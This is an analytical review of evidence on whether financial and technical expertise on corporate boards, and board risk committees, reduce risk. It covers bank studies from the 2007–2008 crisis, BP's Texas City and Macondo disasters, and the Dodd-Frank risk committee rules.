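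Boards changed too little for the researchers to compare the same bank before and after a change. Banks that already favored risk may therefore have chosen to appoint financial experts. The researchers tested one version of this explanation, that powerful chief executives pick experts to rubber-stamp risky strategies, and found no sign of it. They concede that risk-seeking banks might have done even worse without their experts.

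Minton and colleagues offer two explanations in their own summary of the paper. Experts may see opportunities for risk-shifting more clearly than others, in which case they know about the danger and accept it on shareholders' behalf. Or they may be so familiar with complicated securities that they feel comfortable holding them, in which case they underestimate the danger.

### Independence in the same data

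The working paper also tested board independence, with mixed results. Over the whole period, a share of independent directors ten percentage points higher was associated with daily volatility about 0.05 percentage points lower, against an average of 2.25%. The link was weaker before the crisis, when it would have been most useful. Independence had no detectable connection with a bank's capital or its property lending in 2006.

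But banks with a ten-point higher proportion of independent directors were also about seven percentage points more likely to receive TARP money, and the difference was twelve points among larger banks. With controls for property lending and funding, their share returns in the crisis were about five points lower, close to the four points that Erkens and colleagues found across 30 countries.

Receiving TARP money is a poor sign of failure in this sample, because more than half of the banks received it. It was cheap capital at a time when capital was scarce, and Minton and colleagues note that the government may have preferred banks with large, independent boards. Political connections also helped banks get the money, but the study had no data on them. The lower share returns are harder to discount, although they appeared only with the longer list of controls.

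One draft of the TARP study shows no link between financial expertise on a bank's board and whether the bank received TARP money. In another 2010 version, whose sample starts in 2001, banks with more financial experts on their boards were more likely to receive it.

### Boards and chairs with little banking experience

Hau and Thum (2009), in *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, studied the 29 German banks with more than €40 billion of assets. Thirteen were state-owned, and most of these were Landesbanken, regional banks that had grown from serving local savings banks into international lenders. Hau and Thum looked up the careers of 593 supervisory board members and gave each person a point for every "yes" to 14 questions. Three were about education, six about finance (for example, whether the person had worked in a bank or in American financial markets) and five about management.

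Among the owners' representatives, 37% at private banks had worked in a bank, compared with 14% at state-owned banks. Experience in American financial markets was also more common at private banks, at 21% compared with 3%. The average finance score was 1.5 out of six at private banks and 0.4 at state-owned banks.

From January 2007 to September 2008, state-owned banks lost roughly two to three times as much as private banks of similar size. Banks whose boards had lower finance scores also lost more. But state ownership could explain both facts. Landesbanken needed almost €9 billion of new capital from their owners between 1991 and 2005, and critics said the banks had no viable business and bought risky securities to make up for it.

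Hau and Thum tried to isolate the effect of financial competence by predicting it from the number of politicians on each board, and found that predicted competence was related to losses. This step deserves little weight, since politicians mostly sit on the boards of state-owned banks and may influence those banks in other ways, for instance by seeking loans for local companies.

In 2009, Germany began requiring members of bank supervisory boards to have enough knowledge and experience to do their job, and gave the regulator, BaFin, power to check. Boards hardly changed, which limits the reform's value as a natural experiment. Hau, Radach and Thum (2024), in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, scored board competence at the 17 banks that remained in 2023. Scores were slightly higher than in 2008, the ranking was much the same, and state-owned banks were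 still well behind. BaFin had rejected very few candidates.

*Did Good Cajas Extend Bad Loans?* (Cuñat and Garicano, 2010) examines Spain's savings banks, or cajas, which had no shareholders and whose boards represented local governments, depositors, employees and founders. The study recorded the careers of everyone who had chaired each caja since 2001. Cajas whose chairs had banking experience had a share of bad loans about 1.2 percentage points lower in July 2009, when the average was between 4 and 5%. They had also lent less to property developers and builders. Having a chair with a postgraduate education was associated with a bad-loan share about one point lower, and having a chair who had held elected office with a share about 0.8 points higher, though the evidence on elected office is weaker.

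The cajas that did badly had already earned lower profits in 2006, which suggests poor judgement rather than a gamble that went wrong. But the study covers fewer than 40 cajas, and as Cuñat and Garicano say, something they could not observe may explain both the weak chairs and the bad loans.

The finding is also only indirectly about oversight, because a caja's chair had important executive duties. It is mostly that banks do better when the person running them knows banking. The make-up of the rest of the board made little clear difference. Even so, a senior Spanish official quoted by the LSE said the research had helped make caja boards more professional and independent.

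Nuno Fernandes and Eliezer Fich come closer to testing outside directors. According to Minton and colleagues, an early draft measured expertise as directors' average years in banking, and its results were very different from Minton and colleagues' own. The published version, which Hau and colleagues summarise, covers 479 US banks from 2002 to 2008 and separates internal from external experience. Judging by its title, *Are Outside Directors with Greater Board Tenure Valuable?*, internal experience means years on the bank's own board. Banks with more of it had better share returns, more capital and less need of TARP money. External experience had no clear effect on any of these.

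Hau and colleagues list these studies among about 17 on the subject and conclude that competent boards are generally associated with better results. But their list omits the work of Minton and colleagues, and most of the listed studies measure ordinary profits, which are weak evidence about rare disasters.

### Cooperative banks and capital

*Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck, 2015) found the reverse of Hau and Thum's result among smaller German banks. It followed the 200 largest cooperative banks, which belong to their customers, from 2004 to 2009. Banks with ten percentage points more expertise on the board had a bad-loan ratio about 0.12 percentage points higher, against an average of 2.7%, and were no more profitable.

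The researchers defined experts broadly. They included all entrepreneurs and other self-employed people because German law requires merchants to keep accounts, and politicians partly because German regulators treat mayors as financially literate. The researchers suspect that entrepreneurs were overconfident. Local business owners are also typical borrowers from cooperative banks, which could make them favor lending. Banks with bad loans may also seek out experts, although most of these directors were in place before the crisis.

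Gilani, Keasey and Vallascas, in *Board Financial Expertise and the Capital Decisions of US Banks*, asked whether experts want their banks to hold more capital. They studied 572 listed banks from 2001 to 2014. Their definition of an expert covers experience in a financial company, or as a chief financial officer or accountant elsewhere, and also qualifications such as an MBA. They assume that each bank has a target ratio of equity to assets and closes part of the gap every year:

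change in ratio = λ × (target − last year's ratio)

They estimated λ at 0.218. A bank with a target of 10% and a ratio of 8% would therefore gain about 0.44 points in the first year, and would close about 63% of the gap in four years. (The paper gives 99%, because of a slip in the arithmetic.)

Replacing two ordinary independent directors with two financial experts was associated with a capital target about 2.2 percentage points higher; the average target was 10%. Banks with more experts also made up shortfalls against their target a little faster, and were more likely to do so by selling new shares. Banks that replaced an executive with an independent director tended to have a lower target, unless the new director was an expert.

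A fifth more capital is a lot to attribute to two directors, and cautious banks may be more likely to appoint financial experts. Gilani and colleagues tried to account for this in several ways, including by comparing 21 banks that hired an expert after the Dodd-Frank Act with 11 that did not. The result held, but the sample was small and the banks chose whether to hire, so caution could still explain the difference.

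### Expertise in the service of a goal

Financial expertise may make a board better at pursuing its existing goals. If so, experts who answer to shareholders should find profitable gambles that others would miss, and their banks should do better in good years and worse in a crisis. Experts under pressure from regulators, or at banks whose owners want safety, should make their banks safer.

The American results on risk and returns fit this fairly well. Gilani and colleagues' results do too. They found that the link between experts and capital was stronger at the five largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which receive more attention from supervisors. The link was also stronger where the experts had jobs in other financial companies, and so had more to lose from a banking crisis.

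Other results fit poorly with the idea that expert directors serve shareholders' interests. Expert directors were also associated with higher capital targets at ordinary listed banks, where shareholders have the usual reasons to prefer less capital. Private German banks had boards with more expertise and shareholders who could gain from risk, yet they lost less than state-owned banks. Hau and Thum argue that the conflict between shareholders and the public may be a minor problem compared with boards that fail to monitor managers at all. At the cooperative banks, where each member has one vote regardless of stake, expert directors were associated with more bad loans and no extra profit, so it is unclear whose goals they served.

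The American evidence also has a gap. Financial experts on boards were associated with more risk mainly at larger banks. They were associated with higher share returns in 2006 in the full sample, but at larger banks the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. If experts were choosing risks that benefited shareholders, returns should have been higher at the larger banks, where most of the added risk was.

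### Some competence against almost none

The German and Spanish results may come from comparing boards or chairs that knew something about banking with others that knew almost nothing. If so, the first expert or two should help a lot, because a board with none cannot follow a discussion of mortgage securities. Additional experts should add little or nothing.

The state-owned German banks, with an average finance score of 0.4 out of six, fit the idea that banks without financial expertise on their boards do worst. So do the cajas, where half of the most recent chairs had never worked in a bank. American banks allow a direct test because more than a fifth had no financial expert among their independent directors. When Minton and colleagues compared these banks with those that had at least one expert, the results were much the same as in their earlier tests. Banks with an expert still took more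 risk and had worse returns in the crisis.

The cooperative banks do not show the pattern in their loans either. Froneberg and colleagues divided them into four groups by the share of experts on the board:

| Average share of experts | Bad-loan ratio | Z-score | Return on equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.2% | 25.1 | 12.0% |
| 40% | 2.6% | 24.5 | 13.5% |
| 55% | 2.7% | 22.2 | 12.4% |
| 77% | 3.1% | 19.1 | 10.9% |

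Bad loans rise and the Z-score falls at every step. Only profits follow the predicted pattern, rising at first and then falling. These are raw averages. Even the first group had some people the researchers counted as experts, so the table can't show what happens on a board with none.

### Does the kind of expertise matter?

The studies might also disagree because they count different people as financial experts. Here is how four of them would classify the same five candidates, assuming none has other relevant experience or qualifications.

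| Candidate | Minton and colleagues | Hau and Thum (finance points) | Froneberg and colleagues | Gilani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired bank branch manager | Expert | 1 of 6 | Expert | Expert |
| Finance chief of a car maker | Expert | 0 of 6 | Expert | Expert |
| Owner of a building firm | Not expert | 0 of 6 | Expert | Not expert |
| Mayor | Not expert | 0 of 6 | Expert | Not expert |
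| Salaried engineer with an MBA | Not expert | 0 of 6 | Not expert | Expert |

One German study counts mayors as experts, while in the other a mayor lowers the board's average expertise score. This difference alone could explain why the two studies reached opposite conclusions, and it makes the cooperative banks weak evidence about bankers or financiers.

If the kind of expertise matters, knowledge of banking should help more than general knowledge of finance. Cuñat and Garicano's result for chairs is consistent with this, as is Fernandes and Fich's finding that experience on a bank's own board helped but outside experience did not. Most of the experts in Minton and colleagues' study were not bankers, which might be why they did not help. Separate results for the bankers in that study could have settled the question.

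This explanation fails for the two American studies of broad expertise. They define experts in much the same way and probably include many of the same banks, yet Minton and colleagues link experts to less capital and Gilani and colleagues link them to more. The different study periods do not explain the conflict, because Gilani and colleagues found the same result in the pre-crisis years alone. The first study compares larger banks with one another in a single year, while the second also uses changes within each bank over 14 years. The second method better accounts for fixed differences between banks, such as a taste for risk, so its result on capital deserves more weight. Gilani and colleagues did not examine crisis losses, so their study does not overturn the first study's result on those losses.

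Of the three explanations, the kind of expertise fits the most results, but its best support is a link between directors' long service and good management that may not be causal. Banks that have had a decade without serious trouble tend to keep their directors, so long service could be a result of good management. If long service does improve management, regulators face a conflict, because the useful knowledge takes years on the board to acquire and the UK Code treats more than nine years' service as a reason to question a director's independence.

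## Technical expertise on the boards of hazardous companies

At companies that run refineries or drilling rigs, the expertise directors are most likely to lack is in engineering. After an explosion at the oil company BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, investigators urged its board to find somebody who understood refineries. By the time a blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people in 2010, the company had acted on some of this advice.

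### The Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, workers were restarting a unit at Texas City, the third-largest refinery in the United States, after maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a tower 52 metres tall without letting any out. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), nobody noticed because the control-room display was wrong and a separate high-level alarm never went off. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid was 48 metres deep, but the display showed 2.4 metres.

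The liquid overflowed into a pipe at the top of the tower, and the pressure opened relief valves that sent the liquid to a drum with a chimney open to the air. It shot out of the chimney, evaporated and formed a cloud, which the engine of an idling truck probably ignited. The dead were all contractors working in or near temporary trailers, some of which BP had put only 37 metres from the drum. The explosion injured another 180 people and cost more than $1.5 billion.

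BP had plenty of warnings. The same chimney had released flammable material eight times before, and the releases were not investigated by BP or by Amoco, which owned the refinery until the two companies merged. In 2002 BP's engineers proposed connecting the chimney to a flare, which burns off escaping gas, but the company chose a cheaper option. Accidents at the site had killed 23 workers in 30 years. The refinery's health and safety plan for 2005 included a warning that the site would probably kill somebody in the next 12 to 18 months.

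BP also told the refinery to cut its budget by 25% in 1999 and by another 25% for 2005, although it restored some of the second cut after the refinery's manager asked for more money. In 2004 the refinery made over $1 billion in profit, more than any other BP refinery.

### The "best ever" injury rate

BP's senior managers thought safety at the Texas City refinery was improving because fewer people were getting hurt. In July 2004 its managers told BP's head of refining that their injury rate was the "best ever". But the number of leaks rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Three major accidents in 2004 killed three workers, and one of them, a fire, caused $30 million of damage.

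Even deaths hardly affected BP's injury rate, because it counted a death the same as any other injury. At a site with 2,000 workers, three deaths in a year would add only 0.15 injuries per 100 workers.

A change to bonuses at the refinery reinforced the mistake. Until 2003, bonuses depended partly on whether staff completed process safety tasks, such as fixing problems that audits had found. After BP dropped this criterion, the share completed on time fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. In late 2004, consultants surveyed more than 1,000 employees and found an unusual degree of fear of a catastrophe. Workers thought managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about explosions. The refinery's manager accepted the findings, but six days before the explosion he told supervisors that safety performance so far in 2005 might be the best ever.

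The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, known as the Baker Panel after its chairman, James Baker, noted that BP was not alone in using injury rates to judge process safety. OSHA also concentrated its inspections on sites with many injuries. But specialists knew this was a mistake. The engineer Trevor Kletz, whom the CSB cites, had written in 2001 that many companies with serious accidents had had very low injury rates, which made them complacent. A director with a background in process safety would probably have known this.

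### What investigators found about the board

The CSB concluded that BP's board had not effectively overseen the prevention of major accidents. The board had a committee that monitored safety, but no director was specifically responsible for health and safety or had a background in refining or process safety.

The Baker Panel, which BP set up on the CSB's recommendation, examined all five of BP's US refineries. Its terms of reference excluded assigning blame, and it measured the board against best practice without judging whether directors had broken the law. It found a "substantial gulf" between how well BP's process safety systems worked and how well the company thought they worked.

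Part of the problem was that managers combined the figures as they passed them up, so the refining division's reports did not show how individual refineries were doing. The division's 2004 report to the chief executive praised progress on safety without mentioning the three deaths at Texas City.

However, the panel found that managers had told the board's safety committee, in annual reports from 1999 to 2005, about risks from ageing or badly maintained equipment and how they planned to address them. In a speech reported by Claims Journal, the CSB's chair, Carolyn Merritt, said that executives and the board "either did not get, or failed to respond to" audits and information about risk.

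Expertise should help if directors received the audits but did not see how serious the findings were. If the audits never reached them, the first remedy is better reporting, but an expert might still help, because somebody who has run a refinery knows to ask for the number of leaks and overdue inspections even if managers have not offered it.

BP already employed people with this expertise. After three accidents at its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) recommended that company directors monitor the risk of major accidents. In 2004 three of BP's senior engineers, including the process safety manager at Texas City, wrote in a published article on the lessons of Grangemouth that figures on working days lost to injury were a poor guide to process safety. But BP had broken up Amoco's central process safety group after the merger, and the Baker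 Panel thought the specialists had come to have too little power to influence strategy. Their failure to persuade senior managers is the best argument for an expert director, who would have a vote and direct access to the chief executive. A senior executive with the same knowledge and enough authority might do just as well.

An expert on the board would also have been bound by its risk policy. The board required the chief executive to consider how safety and environmental consequences would affect long-term shareholder value, and forbade employees to substitute their own attitude to risk for the shareholders'. Directors could have used this policy to justify spending a lot on safety, since explosions are expensive, but it gave them no reason to consider harm that shareholders would not pay for.

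### The remedies

Investigators proposed three main changes to the way the board oversaw safety:

- The CSB asked the board to appoint another non-executive director, with expertise and experience in both refinery operations and process safety, and to put this person on its safety committee.
- The Baker Panel asked the board to hire an independent monitor for at least five years, who would report every year on how well BP was carrying out the panel's recommendations.
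- Both wanted senior managers to use regular indicators of process safety, and the panel wanted the board to see them as well. Lagging indicators count things that have already gone wrong, such as leaks. Leading indicators measure whether precautions are working, such as the share of inspections done on time.

An expert monitor can tell the board that a refinery is dangerous but, unlike an expert director, cannot vote on the budget or help dismiss the chief executive. However, a monitor can spend much more time at refineries than a part-time director can, and took no part in the board decisions that a director has to defend.

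BP appointed the monitor first. BP (2007) announced that L. Duane Wilson would start that May and report to the chair of the board's safety committee, which would publish a report based on his assessment. Wilson had spent most of his career at the oil company Conoco, where he had been vice president for engineering. He was a member of the Baker Panel, so he knew BP's refineries well but would be assessing progress on advice he had helped to write. His job covered only the five US refineries.

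BP also replaced its safety rules with the Operating Management System, which covered process safety in much more detail and applied to drilling as well as refining. In 2008 the chief executive, Tony Hayward, told shareholders that BP had begun introducing the system across all its operations.

### What had reached Macondo by 2010

On 20 April 2010 the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a rig that BP had hired from the drilling company Transocean, was preparing to leave the Macondo well temporarily. Oil and gas entered the well without the crew noticing, and the blowout that followed caused two explosions. The rig sank two days later, and about five million barrels of oil flowed into the Gulf.

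Unlike Wilson's work, the new management system covered drilling, at least on paper. According to *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), BP announced that it had introduced the system in the Gulf of Mexico by December 2009. But a member of staff told the CSB that the drilling division only started using it in 2010, after BP had planned the well and begun to drill it. The CSB found no evidence that BP then applied the new rules to Macondo.

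The team planning the well used an older method instead, which BP had developed in 2001 to make drilling more efficient. That method defined a risk as an uncertain event that could affect whether the well met its objectives. The team rated the cost of losing control of the well as "medium", or $1 million to $3 million, because it considered only the loss of the well itself, for example through a stuck pipe, and not a blowout. BP later agreed to pay $18.7 billion to settle claims by the US government, more than 6,000 times the upper estimate.

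BP staff drafting a new risk plan for the drilling division found that its lists of risks often left out major accidents. The Macondo team finished its list later the same month without correcting the omission. In June 2010, two months after the blowout, BP's Gulf business was due to adopt the company's newer standard, which dealt specifically with safety and environmental risks.

### The CSB's second look at the board

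The CSB criticised the boards of both BP and Transocean for concentrating on personal safety and commercial risk without ensuring that their companies were preventing major accidents. It thought Transocean's board was less willing than BP's to examine its own failings. BP's board had improved since the Texas City accident in 2005, but the CSB still saw serious problems that left the company vulnerable to another such accident. BP had also had major accidents at Grangemouth in 2000, the Prudhoe Bay oilfield in Alaska in 2006 and Macondo in 2010, and the CSB asked whether a board with this record was sufficiently engaged in process safety.

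It also argued that some directors need relevant training and experience, especially independent directors, who have no career inside the company to draw on.

There is less evidence about BP's board for Macondo than for Texas City. The CSB relied mainly on annual reports and other public documents, which contain what a company chose to tell its shareholders but not what directors asked for or discussed. Ceres, a campaign group, reviewed reports that the ten largest listed oil companies filed the year after the blowout, and rated BP's disclosures about the risks of deepwater drilling as good in four of five categories.

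On 25 May 2016, about five weeks after publishing its criticisms, the CSB closed its recommendation on the expert director. According to its *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, BP had met the recommendation's purpose in another way. BP had added several directors with backgrounds relevant to process safety, its safety committee regularly reviewed indicators, and an independent refining expert advised the committee.

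The two judgements conflict less than they seem to, because the recommendation concerned refinery oversight and the criticisms arose from a drilling accident. But the CSB did not say when the new directors joined, so its decision is not evidence that any of them were on the board in April 2010.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) had closed its recommendation on indicators three years earlier. Its *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2013) lists what BP said it was tracking, including fires, leaks, overdue inspections and progress with the new management system. The CSB relied on BP's statement that the board's committee reviewed these figures. They are much better than an injury rate, but they describe BP's practice in 2013 and may not match what directors saw before Macondo.

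### What BP's two disasters can and cannot show

BP's experience suggests that expertise confined to one division may not help the others. Some of what Wilson knew should have been useful anywhere, such as the lesson that a low injury rate is no protection against explosions. The Deepwater Horizon rig had an excellent injury record. But somebody who has spent a career in refining will not necessarily know which pressure readings in a deep well are alarming, and the adviser to BP's board had no mandate to ask about wells.

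The CSB's recommendation of a director with experience of refinery operations had the same limitation. If BP had followed it exactly in 2007, the new director might have known little about drilling in 2010. Investigators naturally recommend expertise in the operation that has just failed, but a large oil company has other operations, such as drilling and pipelines, where its next disaster may happen. To cover its main dangers, a board would need several specialists or one person who is good at asking the same questions of every division.

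It is much harder to say whether expertise prevents accidents, because a few years without one are weak evidence. BP's five US refineries operated for only about 15 refinery-years between Wilson's appointment and Macondo. If each refinery had a 1-in-100 chance of a major explosion every year and Wilson had no effect on that risk, the chance of no major explosions in that time would still be about 86%.

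The case also does not show that a drilling expert on the board would have prevented the blowout. Directors do not plan wells or read pressure gauges, and the accident happened on another company's rig. At most, such a director could plausibly have kept asking whether the new safety system had reached the drilling teams until somebody checked. That might have changed how BP assessed the risks at Macondo, but managers might also have replied that the system was in place, as BP announced publicly.

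The BP case also does not show whether directors at oil companies without such disasters knew more about drilling. BP had tight budgets, divisions that ran their own affairs and a long record of not learning from accidents, any of which could have mattered more than who sat on the board.

### A review of ten accidents

The Health and Safety Executive's *Exploring the Relationships Between Corporate Governance and Safety* (2023) covers more cases. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation wanted to know whether good corporate governance contributes to good safety. The researchers first searched for earlier studies and kept seven, none of which answered the question. They limited the search to save time and money, and acknowledge that they may have missed relevant work.

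They then turned to disasters, because investigators publish a great deal about failures and very little about plants that run safely. With the regulator, they chose ten cases for which enough independent evidence was available:

- four from the energy industry: Texas City, Macondo, a 2011 explosion at the Pembroke refinery in Wales that killed four people, and the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima in Japan
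- the collapse in 2019 of a dam holding mining waste at Brumadinho in Brazil, which killed 270 people
- the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, treated as one case
- the losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003
- failures in maternity care at two groups of English hospitals, which led to the deaths of mothers and babies

The researchers sorted the findings of each investigation under the six Wates Principles, a British code of governance for large private companies. These cover a company's purpose, the make-up of its board, directors' responsibilities, risk, pay, and relations with people the company affects. Eight themes emerged:

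1. Divisions between departments kept important information from the board.
2. Directors did not understand the risks well enough to judge the advice they were getting.
3. Contractors had a financial interest in telling their clients what they wanted to hear.
4. Organisations failed to learn from earlier accidents, or refused to.
5. Boards were prone to groupthink and optimism, and picked the data that suited them.
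6. Leaders wanted good news. At one of the hospital groups, criticism left board members angry and hurt.
7. Harmful cultures built up gradually as organisations rewarded conduct that contradicted their stated values.
8. Nobody at board level was clearly accountable, and leaders blamed others.

Only the second theme is mainly about expertise. The researchers thought many of the boards could not even act as an informed customer for safety advice. But in the Challenger and Brumadinho cases, senior people overruled others who understood the technical danger better. An expert director could also be overruled if the rest of the board wants good news. The researchers also doubted whether independent directors were independent enough, because they can share their colleagues' biases and come to identify with the organisation.

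Four of the ten cases come from public bodies (NASA and the hospital groups), which have no shareholders. If the same failings appear there, shareholder pressure cannot fully explain them. The comparison is loose, though, because NASA has no company board, and the researchers often had to treat its senior officials as the equivalent.

The researchers concluded that poor governance appears to contribute to poor safety, but that it is not yet clear whether good governance leads to good safety. The second conclusion is fair. The first is weaker, because they had no safe organisations for comparison and acknowledge that the same failings may be common elsewhere. The ten cases also overlap, since two involve BP, two NASA and two English maternity care. The researchers found no new themes by the end, but this is less impressive because several of the cases are so similar.

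They recommended studying organisations that seem to be well governed. There are a few anecdotes of this kind. The CSB's Macondo investigators mention Scottish Power, a British energy company that holds monthly meetings to review process safety figures, from individual sites up to the board. In 2012 the head of the HSE praised its results for both safety and profits. This one example is encouraging, but the safety results may partly reflect the profits, since a profitable company can afford more maintenance.

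### One expert or a competent board

The HSE researchers found little statistical evidence on directors' expertise in earlier studies. The closest is a 2013 review of research on hospital boards. Some of the studies it covers suggest that hospitals do better when directors are well informed and have relevant skills. The review also found some evidence that boards at better hospitals gave priority to safety and set clear, measurable goals. Most of this research compared American hospitals at a single point in time, so the link may exist because good hospitals attract better directors.

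The bank studies are a reason for caution about technical expertise, since the financial experts on American boards may have been too comfortable with complicated securities. Engineers can also become used to danger. The people who ran Texas City understood refining, but they restarted the unit knowing some of its instruments were faulty. This may be why the CSB asked for experience in process safety as well as operations. A director who has only been responsible for output might make the board more confident but no more careful.

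Safety bodies disagree about how many directors need to be experts. The CSB's guidance for offshore companies after Macondo recommends at least one director with the education and experience to assess process safety information. It also recommends a "board champion" to raise process safety at every meeting, along with monthly briefings, site visits and quarterly reviews. The CSB had wanted the offshore safety regulator to issue this guidance, but the regulator declined because it thought it lacked the legal authority.

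The OECD takes a broader approach, encouraging every director and chief executive of a company with major hazards to assess their own knowledge of process safety against a set of questions. A newer British standard, the Institute of Directors' *Business risk management competency for board members of high hazard industries*, similarly describes the skills that everyone who attends board meetings should have in industries such as petrochemicals, nuclear power, rail, offshore energy and fuel storage. Industry leaders and trade associations helped to write it, and the Process Safety Forum maintains it.

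The institute cites the 2005 Buncefield fuel depot explosion in Britain, which cost £1 billion. According to one paper in the HSE review, the board had not questioned the site's official safety report, which described conditions as the company would have liked them to be. Any director, engineer or not, could have caught this by visiting the depot with the report and asking to see a few of the precautions it described.

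A single expert can examine safety in much more depth, but the other directors may leave the subject to that person, who may not know the whole business. Training the whole board spreads responsibility and makes it harder for managers to isolate one awkward director. But a short course will not teach a lawyer to interpret pressure readings, and it may make some directors overconfident. A company with several dangerous businesses probably needs both an expert and training for everyone.

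As at banks, independence rules and conflicts of interest tend to exclude recent employees and people who work for competitors. Retired executives from other companies, such as Wilson, are the obvious candidates, but a specialised industry may have few of them, and their knowledge goes out of date.

Researchers could test whether such directors help without waiting for explosions, because leaks are much more common. Texas City alone had 607 leaks in 2004, up from 399 two years earlier, a rise far too large to be chance if leaks happen independently of one another. If companies published leaks and overdue inspections for each plant, a few dozen companies might be enough to show whether these figures improve after an expert joins the board. Researchers would still need to find out why each company appointed its expert, since companies often do so just after an accident, when they are also spending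 more on repairs that could themselves reduce leaks.

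## Board risk committees, required and voluntary

Directors with the right expertise need time to use it, but full boards must also discuss strategy, pay and accounts, so many hand the study of risk to a committee. After the 2007–2008 financial crisis, Congress required large American banks to have one. As far as researchers can tell, banks that set up a committee only because the law required it became no safer. Banks that already had one by choice show some benefits, mainly where its members had relevant training or experience.

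### What the law requires

Congress considered two proposals for board risk committees, as Wishnick (2026) describes in *The Federal Reserve's Risk Committee Regime*. Senators Charles Schumer and Maria Cantwell wanted the committees at listed companies in every industry, to protect shareholders. Senator Christopher Dodd's proposal covered large financial companies and was meant to protect the financial system. It became part of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

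The Act left the details to the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, which also supervises the holding companies that own banks. The Fed issued its rules in 2014. Balasubramanyan and colleagues list the main requirements:

- The risk committee must be separate from the board's other committees.
- Its chair must be an independent director.
- It must meet at least once a quarter.
- All its members must understand risk management, and at least one must have experience in it.

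At American banks, the required risk management experience must come from a financial company. The risk committee also needs a written charter, has to approve and periodically review the bank's risk policies, and receives reports from the chief risk officer. Only its chair has to be independent.

The Act did not mention a CRO. The Fed required banks with at least $50 billion of assets to have one, and to have that officer report directly to both the chief executive and the committee.

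The committee rule first covered listed banks with at least $10 billion of assets, which had until July 2015 to comply. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $50 billion. Bank Director's *Banks Regain Sovereignty Over Risk Practices* notes that banks between the two thresholds also no longer had to run stress tests, which estimate losses in a hypothetical crisis. The 2018 law exempted banks with $50 billion to $100 billion from most of the Fed's tougher rules but still required them to have risk committees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act (P.L. 115-174)*.

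The $50 billion threshold still applies in 2026, but the Fed wants to raise many of its thresholds. In June its vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress that the Fed was updating them to reflect growth and inflation (Roland, 2026, *US Fed updating regulatory, supervisory thresholds, Bowman says*). Berry (2026) wrote in October that banks would have to be bigger before tougher standards applied (*Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). On 1 December the Fed was still working on a proposal that would adjust its dollar thresholds every five years (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*). Congress set the $50 billion figure for risk committees, so the Fed probably cannot raise it alone.

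### Banks that had to comply

The final version of the study by Balasubramanyan and colleagues, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2024), uses data from 2005 to 2018. They again used difference-in-differences and regression discontinuity, and measured risk by daily share-price volatility, tail risk, expected default frequency, bad loans and the use of derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else).

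*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) summarises 120 estimates of how a required committee or CRO affects risk. Risk was significantly lower in 3% of them, significantly higher in 14%, and not detectably different in the other 83%.

If the rules did nothing and the 120 estimates were independent, the usual 5% test would still produce about three significant results in each direction. The four significant favorable estimates are therefore close to what chance would produce. There are too many significant unfavorable estimates for that, but the 120 estimates repeatedly use the same banks, so a few unusual banks could account for many of them.

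This may have happened with the CRO requirement. In the 2019 working paper, only four banks had to appoint a CRO, compared with 19 that already had one. After the four complied, their daily volatility was higher relative to the others' by about 23% of the median bank's volatility. *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2023), in which Drexel University's LeBow College of Business summarizes a later draft, still describes weak evidence that a required CRO raised risk. Four banks are too few to support that conclusion, and the published version does not draw it. There were also too few banks near $50 billion for regression discontinuity, so the CRO result depends on the other method alone.

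The committee result is better supported, but the working paper's groups were still small. Fourteen banks had to set up a committee and 38 already had one, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

The crisis complicates the comparison too. In the working paper, the two groups of banks had similar risk before the crisis, but it rose more during the crisis at the banks that already had committees. Risk then fell further at those banks, as one would expect from a higher peak, which would make the required committees look less useful than they were. To address this, the paper left out 2008 and 2009, and again found that required committees had no effect on volatility.

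The researchers could check whether a committee was separate, had an independent chair and met every quarter, but they could not tell from directors' published biographies whether any member was an expert in risk. Their study therefore provides good evidence about the existence of committees but little evidence about who should sit on them.

### Banks that chose to have a committee

Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, began with the banks that had a committee before any law required one. They argue that a simple lender does not need one, because the audit committee can judge its risks from loan losses and other accounting figures. A bank that trades derivatives depends on forecasts of what it could lose, and there are no standard rules for making them. Someone on the board must check that the forecasts are reliable, which takes time and specialist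 knowledge.

On this argument, large, complex banks and banks with little capital to absorb mistakes should want a committee most. Data from 2006 fit this prediction. Of 61 banks with more than $10 billion of assets, 24 had a risk committee. Among all the listed banks in the study, committees were more common at banks that were both large and complex, and at banks with less capital. There was also limited evidence that boards with more co-opted directors were less likely to have one, perhaps because a powerful chief executive prefers less scrutiny.

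In the crisis years of 2007 and 2008, large banks that had a board risk committee in 2006 did no better than those without one on volatility, tail risk, bad loans or share returns, and had a lower return on assets.

The researchers then followed large banks from 2003 to 2018 to see what changed when each set up a risk committee. They treated committees formed before 2010 as voluntary and later ones as required.

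| Change | Voluntary committees | Required committees |
|---|---|---|
| Tail risk | Lower | No clear change |
| Share-price volatility | Higher | No clear change |
| Return on equity and share returns | Lower | No clear change |
| Bad loans, if members had more expertise | Lower | No clear change |
| Sharpe ratio, if members had more expertise | Higher | No clear change |

According to the journal's abstract, voluntary adopters "exhibit lower risk", but only their tail risk was lower, and their volatility was higher. This can happen if a bank's worst days become milder and its other days more eventful, which would be an improvement for anyone worried about disasters. But the two measures usually move together, so one of the estimates may be noise.

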